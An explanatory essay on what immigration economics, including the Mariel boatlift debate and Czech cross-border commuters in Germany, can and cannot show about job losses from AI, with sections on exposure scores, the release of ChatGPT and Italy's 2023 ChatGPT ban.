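# What immigration economics can and cannot reveal about jobs lost to AI

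## How immigration studies work and what is being compared with AI

Labour economists have argued for more than thirty years over whether immigration lowers the wages and employment of workers already in the receiving country. Since chatbots and coding assistants began to reach offices in late 2022, economists have asked nearly the same question about artificial intelligence, often using similar research designs.

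In January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted at Davos that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants were millions of AIs (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). People worry that human immigrants will take jobs, change the local culture and be politically disloyal. Harari doubted that this was true of all human immigrants but was certain it would be true of AIs. He acknowledged that AIs would also bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. He said that the "AI immigrants will take many human jobs" but did not explain how.

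Economists who study immigration ask what happens to existing workers when employers gain a new source of labour. The number of jobs is not fixed, so a newcomer who takes one does not necessarily leave somebody else without. Employers who can hire more cheaply may expand, investors may fund more equipment, and newcomers spend their wages in local shops. Economists have to measure whether these responses offset the added competition for work.

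### The standard model

Dustmann and Schönberg (2025), in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, a chapter for the *Handbook of Labor Economics*, sort several decades of immigration studies by the question each one answers. They start from the model that underlies most of the field. Firms combine capital K (machines, buildings, software) with labour L to make output Y:

Y = A · L^(1−α) · K^α

A is productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of output, and a conventional value is one third. Immigration enters as a supply shock, a sudden rise in the labour available to employers. The size of the shock is the number of arrivals divided by the number of employed native workers, where "native" means everyone already in the labour market when the newcomers arrive, including earlier immigrants.

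In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and in this model that depends on how much capital each worker has. The percentage change in the wage is α times the percentage change in capital per worker. If the number of workers rises by ten per cent and the amount of capital stays the same, each worker has roughly ten per cent less capital, so with α at one third the wage falls by about 3.3 per cent.

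Capital need not stay put, though. More hands make each machine more profitable, and the higher return draws in investment. How much it draws in depends on λ, the inverse elasticity of capital supply, which is a number for how steeply the price of capital must rise before investors provide more. For each extra per cent of labour, capital grows by (1−α)/(1−α+λ) per cent. Putting that into the wage rule gives the response of wages to one per cent more labour:

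−αλ / (1−α+λ)

If capital is fixed, λ is infinite and the expression becomes −α, which again gives a 3.3 per cent fall in wages. If investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged price, λ is zero, capital grows by the same 10 per cent as labour, and wages do not change. If λ is 1, capital grows by 4 per cent and wages fall by 2 per cent. The formula is a linear approximation that works best for small shocks. With fixed capital, the exact fall is about 3.1 per cent.

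So the result depends heavily on λ, and nobody has measured it well. Dustmann and Schönberg know of no study that directly estimates the local supply elasticity of capital, and researchers often just assume one of the extremes. The 3.3 per cent, the model's worst case, is also somewhat doubtful. Dustmann and Schönberg use a review of 151 studies unrelated to immigration as a benchmark. It implies that one per cent more labour lowers wages by about 1.8 per cent on average, more than five times the model's worst case. Most immigration studies imply much smaller falls, some close to zero, possibly because firms change their production methods when workers arrive, which the basic model rules out.

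The arithmetic so far also assumes that native workers keep working whatever the wage. If some leave as pay drops, the shock lowers native employment as well as wages. Suppose half a per cent of native workers stop working or move away for each one per cent cut in wages. With capital fixed, a ten per cent supply shock then lowers wages by 2.9 per cent and native employment by 1.4 per cent, or one native departure for every seven arrivals. Angrist (2024), in *Do Immigrants Take American Jobs?*, lecture notes for an MIT course, reaches a similar result from simple supply and demand, with natives losing jobs but fewer than one per arrival. The loss approaches one for one only at the extremes, when employers want a set number of workers regardless of the wage, or when native workers quit at the slightest cut.

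In this model, people "lose" jobs only by leaving when the pay is no longer worth it to them, and Dustmann and Schönberg count the absence of involuntary job loss among the model's shortcomings. Angrist notes that the simple version also assumes that immigrants and natives are interchangeable, that immigrants work for whatever wage they can get, and that they neither buy anything nor bring any capital that would create work for natives. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for people and needs to be reexamined for software.

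### How economists isolate the shock

To estimate immigration's effects, economists need places, groups or firms that received different amounts of immigration for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. The Mariel boatlift of 1980, for example, added about 7 per cent to Miami's labour force because of events in Cuba, so economists could compare Miami with cities that had no such influx. Other studies compare many regions, relating each region's change in wages or jobs to its inflow of immigrants. But immigrants tend to go where work is plentiful, which makes immigration's effect on natives look better than it is. To correct for this, economists usually rely on a shift-share design, which predicts each region's inflow from where earlier immigrants settled and from national immigration trends.

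Native workers can also move, and when they leave a region, the effects of a local shock spread across the country. In a 2003 paper, George Borjas therefore divided the national workforce into groups with similar education and experience, and compared groups that many immigrants had joined with groups that few had. Firm-level studies use chance events, mainly the US visa lotteries, to compare firms that won workers with firms that did not. In structural simulations, economists estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one type of worker for another when relative wages change. They then use a model to calculate how a given inflow affected everyone's pay.

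Dustmann and Schönberg spend much of their chapter warning against treating results from different study designs as interchangeable. In a competitive market, one firm's lottery win cannot shift the going wage, and the winner may grow by taking business from a competitor the study does not observe. Structural simulations do yield economy-wide effects, but researchers have to assume whatever they cannot estimate. Two well-known simulations for the United States disagree even on whether immigration raised or lowered native wages, mainly because they use different assumptions about capital and about how closely immigrants resemble natives. Results also vary within a single design. Among regional comparisons, the most negative studies find that a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the labour force cuts native wages by 0.8 to 0.95 per cent, while others find almost no effect.

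Research on AI and jobs has counterparts to all of these designs, but some are more common than others. Most studies start from a score of how exposed jobs are to AI. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning researchers should help forecast AI's effects on work, describes structural models of AI as still relatively scarce.

### What an AI exposure score is

Immigration researchers can count arrivals, but nobody can count AI workers in the same way. Researchers studying AI instead use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. A review of this research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, uses "exposure" only for how likely AI is to augment or replace an occupation's tasks, and "usage" for how much people in the occupation use AI now.

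Researchers usually begin with a list of the tasks that make up a job. Raters, either people or language models, judge whether AI could do each task or greatly speed it up. Suppose an invoice clerk has ten tasks and the raters answer yes for seven of them, including matching invoices to orders. The occupation then scores 0.7, or a little more or less if the raters give some tasks greater weight.

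A usage score is based on evidence of what clerks do with AI, so a clerk whose employer has bought no AI tools would score 0.7 for exposure and zero for usage. Brookings finds a similar pattern in several clerical and office occupations, which rank high on exposure and low on current use. Exposure measures also disagree with each other. Researchers typically pick one, rank occupations by it, divide the ranking into fifths and compare the groups with employment records.

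An exposure score is a poor substitute for a supply shock because it does not measure a quantity of labour. In the wage formula, a ten per cent shock means ten extra workers for every hundred. An exposure of 0.7 does not correspond to any number of workers, so it cannot be put into the formula. The score also does not distinguish help from replacement, so a rater's yes can apply both to a clerk who now handles three times as many invoices and to one whom the employer no longer needs.

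Occupations highly exposed to AI may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to AI. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. The last of these complicates any comparison between the immigration and AI literatures.

### Relative and total effects

Suppose two occupations employ 100 workers each, and AI can do much of the work in only one of them. A researcher who compares their growth afterwards measures a relative effect, which is the change in the more affected group minus the change in the less affected one. The total effect is the change for everybody compared with a world in which the shock never happened. Here are four possible outcomes, assuming employment would otherwise have stayed flat.

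| What happens | Exposed occupation | Other occupation | Relative effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers move from the exposed occupation to the other | 90 | 110 | −20 points | No jobs lost |
| Ten workers lose jobs in the exposed occupation only | 90 | 100 | −10 points | 10 jobs lost |
| Both occupations lose ten workers | 90 | 90 | 0 points | 20 jobs lost |
| Both grow, the exposed one more slowly | 105 | 115 | −10 points | 20 jobs gained |

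The case with the largest gap between the two occupations has no job losses, while the largest losses occur in a case with no gap. A ten-point gap is consistent with either ten jobs lost or twenty gained. The relative effect can be used to measure the total effect only if the shock didn't affect the other occupation. That condition fails if workers change occupation or customers have less money to spend.

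The standard model has the same problem. In a simple example, low-skilled and high-skilled workers each earn half of the wage bill, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. Immigration adds 20 per cent to the low-skilled group and nobody to the high-skilled one, and all the natives keep working. If capital adjusts fully, low-skilled wages fall by 5 per cent, high-skilled wages rise by 5 per cent, and the average does not change. If capital is fixed, low-skilled wages fall by 8.3 per cent, high-skilled wages rise by 1.7 per cent, and the average falls by 3.3 per cent. The two groups' wage changes differ by ten percentage points in both cases, so a researcher who knows only that difference cannot tell whether the average wage fell.

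Skill-group studies measure only the gap between groups, which Dustmann and Schönberg call a partial effect, because the statistical method subtracts whatever changed for everybody in a given year. A few immigration studies use the same method to compare occupations that many immigrants entered with occupations that few did. Research that sorts occupations by AI exposure does much the same calculation, with an exposure score in place of the number of immigrants. This similarity is an inference from the two calculations, but if it holds, a fall in employment in exposed occupations relative to others is weak evidence about the number of jobs in the economy. Regional comparisons come closer to a total effect, since a region's average includes both the workers who gain and those who lose. Even so, some of a region's losses can shift to other regions when native workers move away.

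### Four differences between an immigrant and an AI system

Whether AI counts as labour in the model depends on how closely it substitutes for workers. Under the wage rule, ten per cent more labour with the same capital lowers wages by 3.3 per cent, while ten per cent more capital with the same workforce raises them by 3.3 per cent. The predicted effect on pay is therefore negative if AI is treated as extra workers and positive if it is treated as extra machinery. Economists dispute how closely immigrants substitute for natives of similar schooling, but all sides of that dispute count immigrants as labour.

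*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical paper, models AI as capital that can replace labour to varying degrees. If the replacement is perfect, wages fall. In the paper's baseline, where the elasticity of substitution is 2, a ten per cent expansion of AI lowers wages by about 1 per cent through displacement, but higher productivity more than offsets the loss. Whether wages rise or fall depends on the assumed elasticity, which for AI is still largely a guess.

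Immigrants rent flats and buy groceries, and the jobs their spending creates are the consumption effect. Dustmann and Schönberg point to research on asylum seekers in Germany, who mostly could not take jobs at first but did spend money. Auer and Götz found that their arrival lowered local unemployment and created jobs, chiefly in services, public administration and social work. An AI system has no wages to spend. The money an employer saves by using it goes to customers through lower prices or to shareholders through profits, but they may spend it in another town or country.

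Two inputs are complements if a cheaper supply of one raises demand for the other, and complementarity is why high-skilled natives gained in the example with two skill groups. Dustmann and Schönberg give the case of native plumbers who move into certification or office work after immigrant plumbers arrive. This depends on natives having jobs to move into that the immigrants cannot easily take. Language and formal qualifications often keep recent immigrants out of office work, but they are no obstacle to a language model. Brookings puts clerical and administrative work among the occupations most exposed to AI, so AI may compete first for the office jobs that the plumbers moved into. Workers whose jobs depend on physical presence could be the ones who complement AI instead.

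AI and immigration may also differ in speed. Harari's AI immigrants "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas", whereas the foreign-born share of Britain's population took from 1997 to 2005 to rise by the three percentage points that economists have studied. When a shock arrives faster than investment can adjust, its effect is closer to the fixed-capital end of the wage formula, where the losses are. But firms take longer to reorganise than to copy software. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, and when its review appeared, fewer than one in five American firms used AI in any capacity.

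*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people but, unlike people, spend no time searching. The AI workers end up with about a third of the work. Human employment drops sharply when they enter, then recovers about half the loss. When AI is much cheaper than people, employers dismiss staff. As its price approaches the human wage, the dismissals stop, but AI applicants still win the openings that come up. Immigration economists call this crowding out, where incumbents keep their jobs and the losses fall on entrants, the people trying to get hired. The result depends a good deal on the assumption of instant applications, but it shows that a researcher who counted only layoffs could find none in a market where AI had taken human work.

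## The Mariel boatlift of 1980 and the release of ChatGPT

On 20 April 1980 Fidel Castro declared that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. Cuban Americans in Florida organised a flotilla of private boats, and by the autumn about 125,000 people had crossed, most of them by early June. Roughly half settled permanently in Miami, increasing its labour force by about 7 per cent.

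The refugees came when Castro let them leave and went where earlier Cuban refugees already lived, so the state of Miami's economy had little to do with their arrival. Economists still disagree about whether their arrival made Miami's workers do worse than workers in similar cities.

### Card's four comparison cities

David Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, which reached about 1,200 people a month in Miami. He used Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa–St Petersburg to estimate what would have happened in Miami without the boatlift, because they had large black and Hispanic populations and their employment grew at about the same pace as Miami's between 1976 and 1984. He estimated the boatlift's effect by subtracting the change in these cities from the change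 in Miami, a method called difference-in-differences.

Miami's unemployment rate rose from 5.0 per cent in April 1980 to 7.1 per cent in July. The refugees can't account for all of that increase, because unemployment rose in much the same way in the rest of Florida and the country that summer.

Card found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cubans between 1979 and 1985. Black workers' pay in Miami held steady until 1981 while it fell in the four comparison cities. It dipped in 1982 and 1983, which Card attributed to the recession because the refugees had by then been in Miami for two years. He also ranked non-Cuban workers by the wage predicted from their schooling, experience, sex and race, and found that wages in the bottom quarter did not fall relative to those in the top quarter. Cubans' average wage fell, but Card concluded that this was because the newcomers earned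 about a third less than other Cubans, not because anyone's pay was cut.

Card thought Miami took in so many workers easily partly because some people who would otherwise have moved there went elsewhere. The city's population growth slowed from 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s to 1.4 per cent after the boatlift, a sharper slowdown than in the rest of Florida. Miami also had clothing factories and service firms that were used to hiring immigrants, and poor English was less of a handicap there than in most cities. He warned that all this made Miami untypical.

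*How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds another explanation. It reports that after the boatlift, people in Miami used computers at work less than people in cities that had started with similar kinds of jobs, and this was true even among non-Hispanic workers with the same industry, occupation and education. Employers who could easily hire low-skilled workers apparently chose methods that used more of them. If employers still behave this way, AI will spread faster where workers are scarce and expensive, and its use in an occupation will depend partly on that occupation's labour market.

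### Borjas looks at men without a high school diploma

Card's result was for a quarter of a century the standard example of a labour market absorbing immigrants without harm. George Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, objected that Card had looked at the wrong workers. About 60 per cent of the adult refugees had not finished high school. Borjas estimated that the boatlift increased Miami's workforce by 8.4 per cent, but the number of high school dropouts in it by 18.4 per cent and the number of college graduates by only 3.4 per cent. Any harm should therefore show up among dropouts, and the only dropouts for whom Card had reported separate figures were black.

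Borjas narrowed the group further, to non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59. The survey did not record country of birth before 1994, so he excluded Hispanics as a rough way to exclude immigrants. He excluded women because they were entering the workforce at different rates in different cities. In the survey's March supplement, which covers the previous year's earnings, men in this group earned about 10 per cent less in Miami than elsewhere before the boatlift. The gap grew to about a third by 1985 and returned to its earlier level by 1990.

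He also objected to the comparison cities. Card had chosen them partly because their job growth up to 1984, four years after the refugees landed, resembled Miami's. If the boatlift had hurt Miami, this method would select cities that were doing badly for some other reason and so hide the damage. In the last years before the boatlift, employment grew by about 15 per cent in Miami and 7 per cent in Card's four cities. Borjas instead used the four places ranked closest to Miami by employment growth in those years: Anaheim, Rochester, San Jose and the Long Island suburbs of New York. Between 1979 and 1985, dropouts' wages in Miami fell by 22 per cent relative to Card's cities and by 35 per cent relative to Borjas's.

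To show that he had not picked a convenient set, Borjas then ran the comparison against every possible group of four from the 43 other cities in the data, 123,410 groups in all. The average estimate was a fall of about 25 per cent. This answers the complaint about control cities, but all the comparisons use the same few Miami men, and before 1990 the March supplement caught fewer than twenty of them in an average year. If those men gave a misleading picture of Miami's dropouts, every estimate contains the same error.

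The regular monthly interviews, which cover current pay, included about twice as many of these men and show a smaller fall. The fall was about 5 per cent relative to Card's cities and more than 10 per cent relative to Borjas's preferred ones. Borjas combined the sources and settled on 10 to 30 per cent. The number of dropouts had risen by about a fifth, so each 1 per cent increase would have cut their wages by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

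The timing of the wage loss is also a difficulty for Borjas. In the standard model, wages fall most at the start and recover as investment catches up, but in the March data the loss deepened until about 1986. Borjas suggested that employers may have been slow to cut pay. He also acknowledged that riots in 1980 and the growing drug trade changed Miami's economy in ways the model leaves out.

### The case for a larger sample

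Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, re-examined the boatlift with the synthetic control method. An algorithm finds the weighted average of other cities that best matches Miami before the boatlift, and the researcher then compares Miami with that average. Borjas had also used the method, and had shown that the weights depend on which characteristics the researcher chooses to match. When he matched Miami's Hispanic share, Los Angeles made up more than half of the average. When he matched the Cuban share, Los Angeles dropped out and Newark had the largest weight.

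In the 2017 revision of their paper, Peri and Yasenov used all non-Cuban dropouts aged 19 to 65, including women. That gave them about 150 people a year in the monthly data from 1979. They matched Miami on its record back to the early 1970s, whereas Borjas had started in 1977. They found no significant gap in wages or unemployment between 1981 and 1983, and most of their wage estimates were slightly positive.

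They also tried to explain how Borjas had got his result. Measured against the 1980 census, a city's average dropout wage was typically off by about 12 per cent in the March data and 7 per cent in the monthly data. They then split the dropouts by sex, ethnicity and age in all 27 combinations. Wages in the smallest groups rose and fell sharply both before and after the boatlift, and the largest drop was in the combination Borjas had chosen.

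*The Wage Impact of the Marielitos: Additional Evidence* (Borjas 2016) had already criticized the first version of Peri and Yasenov's study for counting 16- to 18-year-olds who were still at school as dropouts and for including Hispanic immigrants who had arrived during the 1980s. The first objection was a good one, but it no longer applies, since the revised sample starts at 19 and the result is the same. The second still has more force, though Peri and Yasenov also looked at non-Hispanic men separately and found no drop in wages in the years right after the boatlift.

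Peri and Yasenov also disagree with Borjas about which years count. They trust only 1981 and 1982, because by 1985 the Cuban share of Miami's dropouts was back to its level before the boatlift, and a recession and a crackdown on drugs hit the city in between. Borjas finds the largest losses in 1984 to 1986.

### The changing make-up of the sample

In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt (2019; first version 2017) found that the racial mix of the sampled Miami dropouts had changed around the time of the boatlift, for reasons unrelated to it. In the March data, the black share of Borjas's group jumped from 36 per cent for 1978 to 63 per cent for 1979. The two surveys contained only 22 and 17 men from this group, so a handful of interviews could have caused the jump.

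Black men earned less than white men, so a larger black share would lower the average wage even if nobody's pay changed. Suppose white dropouts earn $10 and black dropouts $7. With a black share of 36 per cent the average is $8.92, and with 63 per cent it is $8.11, a fall of 9 per cent. Card had noticed the same problem in the wages of Miami's Cubans.

Borjas (2017), in *Still More on Mariel*, replied that the timing does not fit, because the black share jumped before the boatlift and then barely moved until 1983, while wages were falling. He also adjusted each man's wage for race. The table gives his estimates, all for the same men from 1984 to 1986 and relative to all the other cities. I converted them from logarithms to percentages.

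| How Borjas adjusted wages | March data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|
| For age only, as in the original paper | −32% | −8% |
| For age and race | −22% | −4% |
| As above, letting the racial pay gap differ by city, by schooling and by age | −24% | −8% |
| As above, letting it differ for every combination of the three | 0% | −3% |

The last row is the adjustment that Clemens favoured. Borjas objected that it adds 2,816 variables to a survey of fewer than 9,000 people, which leaves little variation to measure, and that it may remove the effect he was looking for. If the refugees competed mainly with black workers, then the boatlift itself widened the racial pay gap among Miami's dropouts, and an adjustment that removes the widening also removes the damage. That is plausible, because more than half of Miami's non-Hispanic dropouts were black. But the gap could also have widened because the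 survey happened to interview a few unusually poor men, and a sample of seventeen men a year is too small to show which explanation is right.

A 30 per cent fall in wages looks too big to believe, because it appears only in the noisier data and shrinks when researchers account for who was interviewed. A fall of a few per cent among the least educated, or no fall at all, is harder to rule out.

Even if the boatlift lowered dropouts' wages, that would not show how it affected other workers. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours immigration, quotes a later paper by Borjas and Joan Monras in which the boatlift lowered dropouts' wages but raised those of workers who had finished high school. If so, comparing the two groups' wages would overstate the harm to dropouts.

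### Help-wanted advertisements

*Job Vacancies and Immigration* (Anastasopoulos, Borjas and two colleagues, 2018) describes the rival Mariel estimates as giving the reader "a menu of choices." To leave researchers fewer choices, it uses an index of help-wanted advertisements that the Conference Board, a business research group, had compiled since 1951 from one newspaper in each of 51 cities. The index isn't divided into subgroups, so researchers couldn't choose which one to study.

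In the expanded paper, *Job Vacancies, the Beveridge Curve, and Supply Shocks*, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2019) report that job advertising in the *Miami Herald* fell relative to that in other cities for four or five years and then recovered. They also read a large sample of the advertisements and found that low-skilled jobs had declined most. A smaller sample in the first version had shown only a slight decline.

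Job advertisements avoid the problem of a sample of seventeen men, but they don't measure wages, and a drop in them can mean different things. Employers may have had fewer jobs to offer, or they may have filled the same jobs without advertising, from applicants they already had. The paper lends some support to the second explanation. Miami briefly had more vacancies at any given unemployment rate, then fewer, as would happen if refugees took jobs quickly and for less pay. Natives could have lost out in either case. A fall in online job postings for AI-exposed work is similarly ambiguous, because software that speeds up recruitment would also shorten the time a vacancy stays open.

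### ChatGPT as a dated shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers studying AI have since used that date as a dividing line, somewhat as economists studying Miami used April 1980. The best-known study of US payroll records, for example, compares young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations before and after the release. Like the boatlift, the release was sudden and unrelated to the state of the labour market.

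ChatGPT, though, became available in Atlanta and Miami on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected city to use as a comparison, as Card used Atlanta. They compare occupations instead, and can estimate only the effect on some occupations relative to others. Most of the Mariel refugees also came within six weeks, while offices took up chatbots unevenly over years.

Comparing two groups before and after an event also requires that they were on parallel trends beforehand. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) checked this using unemployment risk, a measure of how likely workers in an occupation are to end up on unemployment insurance. Exposed occupations, such as computing, normally have a risk 20 to 80 per cent lower than less exposed ones, such as construction. In the most exposed fifths of occupations, the risk reached a low in early 2022, began to rise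 months before ChatGPT was released, and levelled off after the release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index of unemployment risk in exposed jobs climbs from 100 to 112 in the three quarters before ChatGPT's release and stays at 112 for the next four quarters. A researcher who measures from early 2022 finds a rise of 12 per cent and may blame ChatGPT for it. One who measures from the release finds no change. One who assumes that the earlier climb would have continued expects 128, and concludes that ChatGPT protected these workers. Borjas and his critics faced the same problem with Mariel, because their results depended a good deal on whether the baseline began in 1973, 1977 or 1979.

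The early rise in risk is a strong reason to doubt that ChatGPT started the trouble in exposed occupations. Over-hiring during the pandemic is one of several other explanations. The early rise is weaker evidence that AI has done nothing since, because risk might have come back down without it. Unemployment insurance records also miss some losses. Frank and colleagues point out that the records omit people who move to a worse job without claiming. New graduates who have never been hired generally cannot claim either, and they would suffer first if AI reduces hiring without causing layoffs.

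### Italy switches ChatGPT off

The nearest AI equivalent to a local shock removed access to the technology instead of introducing it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection agency banned ChatGPT over concerns about consent and personal data, and the ban lasted a month (Savat 2023, *A cautionary tale*). The agency's reasons were unrelated to Italian employment, and neighbouring countries kept their access. In principle, this makes the ban a better experiment than ChatGPT's release, because researchers can compare Italy with those countries.

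*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Many Italians found ways around the ban, so the recovery does not mean that programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT. Other studies of GitHub during the ban found much smaller effects on output, or none on average. Studies of the Mariel boatlift disagree in a similar way.

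A second study, by researchers in St. Louis and Singapore, compared the stock market values of Italian firms across industries while the ban was in force. According to Washington University in St. Louis, whose business school took part, the researchers concluded that the ban had hurt firms' productivity and changed how investors behaved. Share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so they can rise either because investors expect its staff to get more done or because they expect it to need fewer staff.

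Neither the code nor the share prices measure jobs or wages, and a month is a very short time to look for changes in either. Few employers would hire extra staff to replace a chatbot that might be back in a few weeks, and someone who has come to rely on a tool may be slower the day after losing it than before they had it. The ban mostly showed the effects of a sudden interruption.

### What a single date can show about AI

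Economists at least knew the size of the Mariel shock. Borjas could divide the fall in wages by the rise in the number of high school dropouts, about a fifth, and compare the result with other studies. Exposure scores don't measure the size of the AI shock, so if employment in exposed occupations fell by 5 per cent relative to others after November 2022, economists could not tell how much employment falls for a given amount of AI use.

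Matching the shock to the right workers is also harder for AI. Census data could show that most of the Mariel refugees had not finished high school. For AI, the match depends on an exposure score, and different scores give different results, so researchers have more ways to choose the affected group than Borjas did. Large payroll files solve the problem of a sample of seventeen men, but researchers must still choose the affected group, and the size of the files can give a false sense of precision. Peri and Yasenov criticised Card for treating every worker in Miami as independent evidence when anything that hit the city hit all of them together. The same problem would arise with payroll data on a million programmers, because a rise in interest rates or the end of a hiring boom would affect them all at once.

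Economists who studied Mariel developed a useful check, which is to look for the same effect where no boatlift happened. Borjas measured the change in dropouts' wages around 18 possible dates in each of 43 other cities, and Miami's fall was among the worst 1 per cent of these 774 comparisons. AI researchers could test other dates for the release of ChatGPT in the same way. If the break in early 2022 was as large as the one in November 2022, the actual release date would not stand out.

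A test of Card's method can also mislead. In 1994 Castro threatened a second boatlift, and the United States diverted the boats to its base at Guantánamo Bay. The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger treated this as a boatlift that never happened and applied Card's method. They found that black unemployment in Miami had risen anyway, which seemed to show that the method could easily find an effect where there was none. But the 2000 census later showed that many of those refugees had reached the United States in 1995. Using a better comparison group, Peri and Yasenov found no significant change in Miami after 1994.

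An event's date is most useful for measuring effects in the months just after it, before other events affect the labour market. Those months were informative for Mariel because nearly all the refugees had already arrived. In the months after ChatGPT's release, fewer firms were using AI than at any time since, so finding little change in 2023 is weak evidence about what happens when most firms use it. A sharp change right after the release, in a line of work that adopted ChatGPT at once, would be good evidence of an effect on that work. The date is much less useful for measuring slower losses, because by the time they build up, the labour market has had several other shocks, including better AI models.

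## Czech commuters in Germany, who worked there but did not shop there

The Mariel refugees lived and worked in Miami, so their spending on rent and groceries created some work for other people in the city. From January 1991, a German policy let Czechs take jobs in German towns near the border but required them to go home at night, and they spent little of their pay in Germany. An AI system is a more extreme case, because it does a job and buys nothing.

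### Permits to work but not to live there

The German government announced the scheme in September 1990 to help employers recruit, since reunification had raised the demand for labour. It covered 21 districts within about 80 kilometres of the Czech border. Permits lasted up to two years, were renewable, and were valid in any trade. But Czech commuters could not legally rent a flat, because tenants and landlords both had to file papers with the local registry.

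Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2016), in *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment*, tracked the effects using German social security records, which cover about three quarters of all workers and omit mainly civil servants and the self-employed. They excluded districts near the old border with East Germany, where East Germans were also arriving, and kept 13 rural districts with about 333,000 workers. These records removed the worry that results depended on who happened to be interviewed, which had been a problem when Borjas and his critics argued over about seventeen men a year.

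By June 1992 the Czech share of employment had risen from almost nothing to about 3 per cent, or 10,000 people. The share was about 10 per cent in the municipalities nearest the border and close to zero more than 50 kilometres away, because few people will commute that far. Half of the commuters had no vocational qualification, compared with just over a quarter of the existing workforce. A quarter of the commuters worked in construction. They earned about 26 per cent less than Germans of the same age, sex and education in the same municipality.

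The commuters, like other immigrants, may have gone where work was plentiful. Dustmann and colleagues therefore used each municipality's distance from the nearest border crossing to predict how many Czechs would come, and compared native workers in places with high and low predictions. They also included 24 similar districts further inland. Distance from the border had not predicted changes in native jobs or pay before 1990. A simple comparison of places with many and few Czechs put the loss of native employment at 0.26 per cent for each percentage point of Czech workers, while the comparison based on distance put it at 0.93 per cent.

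### Ninety-three fewer natives for every hundred Czechs

That loss built up over the three years to 1993. Over the same period, each percentage point of Czech workers lowered native wages by about 0.13 per cent. In a town with 1,000 workers, 100 commuters would therefore have left native wages 1.3 per cent lower and native employment 93 lower than otherwise, so only seven more people would have had jobs there. Real wages were growing by about 3 per cent a year, so most natives who kept their jobs got smaller rises rather than pay cuts.

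The standard model predicts nearly the reverse. With capital fixed, a ten per cent supply shock lowers wages by 2.9 per cent and native employment by only 1.4 per cent. Dustmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Natives may have had good alternatives, such as jobs in the next district or unemployment benefits, and so gave up local work when pay fell slightly. Or contracts and custom may have stopped wages from falling. Employers would then have had little reason to expand, and each Czech they hired would have meant one fewer job for natives.

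For each percentage-point rise in the Czech share of local employment, employment fell by 1.4 per cent among unskilled natives and 0.5 per cent among skilled natives. Fewer than 4 per cent of the commuters were over 50, yet employment fell most among natives over 50, while wages fell most among those under 30. Older workers could retire early or claim generous benefits, and employers may have found it easier to limit young workers' pay rises than to cut older workers' pay.

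Dustmann and colleagues also treated the most affected half of the region as a single unit and compared it with a weighted average of districts elsewhere. If native workers had simply taken jobs in the next village, the region would have lost less native employment than its municipalities did. The regional loss was if anything larger, at about 1.4 per cent for each point.

### Incumbents and entrants

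The records, which follow each person from year to year, don't support the conclusion that German employers replaced 93 native workers with 100 Czechs. *The Effects of Immigration on Places and People* (Dustmann, Otten and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the same border and splits the loss into its parts. It estimates a slightly smaller total loss of 0.87 per cent for each percentage point of Czech workers. In a town with 1,000 native workers and 100 new commuters, the loss breaks down as follows.

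| Change by 1993 | Effect on native employment |
|---|---|
| Incumbents who were no longer in work (displacement) | 14 fewer |
| Natives whom local employers would otherwise have hired (crowding out) | 77 fewer |
| Incumbents who would otherwise have left for a job elsewhere | 4 more |
| Total | 87 fewer |

The last of the three effects is too small to tell apart from chance. Crowding out accounts for 88 per cent of the total.

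Employers could take on so many commuters with so few dismissals because turnover was already high. Before the scheme, about 17 per cent of the workers in a municipality left its workforce each year, and about as many joined. In the town of 1,000, that meant about 500 hires in three years. Employers only had to give 77 of those jobs to Czechs instead of natives.

By 1995 the displacement effect had fallen from 14 people to about 3, which is indistinguishable from zero, while crowding out was still at 70. The recovery may be partly due to commuters leaving. After complaints that the scheme was hurting native workers, officials applied the rules more strictly, and the Czech share of employment fell from 1994 onward.

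Although the average effect on incumbents was small, the effect on the oldest was large. For each percentage point of Czech workers in local employment, natives over 50 who had a job in 1990 were 1.1 percentage points more likely to be out of work three years later, and the effect had not shrunk after five years. They made up about 16 per cent of the workforce, enough for their losses alone to account for the whole average displacement effect. Younger incumbents, taken together, seem to have kept their jobs.

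Nobody can say exactly what happened to the 77 people who were not hired, because no record links a person to a job that went to someone else. About two thirds of them would have been people without jobs, and the rest would have come from jobs in other municipalities. Two findings by Dustmann and colleagues give a partial answer. Among natives who were out of work in 1990 and had last worked in the area, each percentage point of Czech workers reduced the chance of having a job three years later by 0.4 percentage points, about three times the effect on incumbents, and cut the pay of those who did find work by 0.7 per cent. Young people also took up about 1.3 per cent more apprenticeships for each point, so some of the missing hires were still in training.

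### How a local average can mislead

For each percentage-point increase in the Czech share of workers, average pay in the affected municipalities fell by less than 0.01 per cent, but the pay of natives who stayed in work in the same municipality fell by 0.19 per cent by 1993 and 0.25 per cent by 1995.

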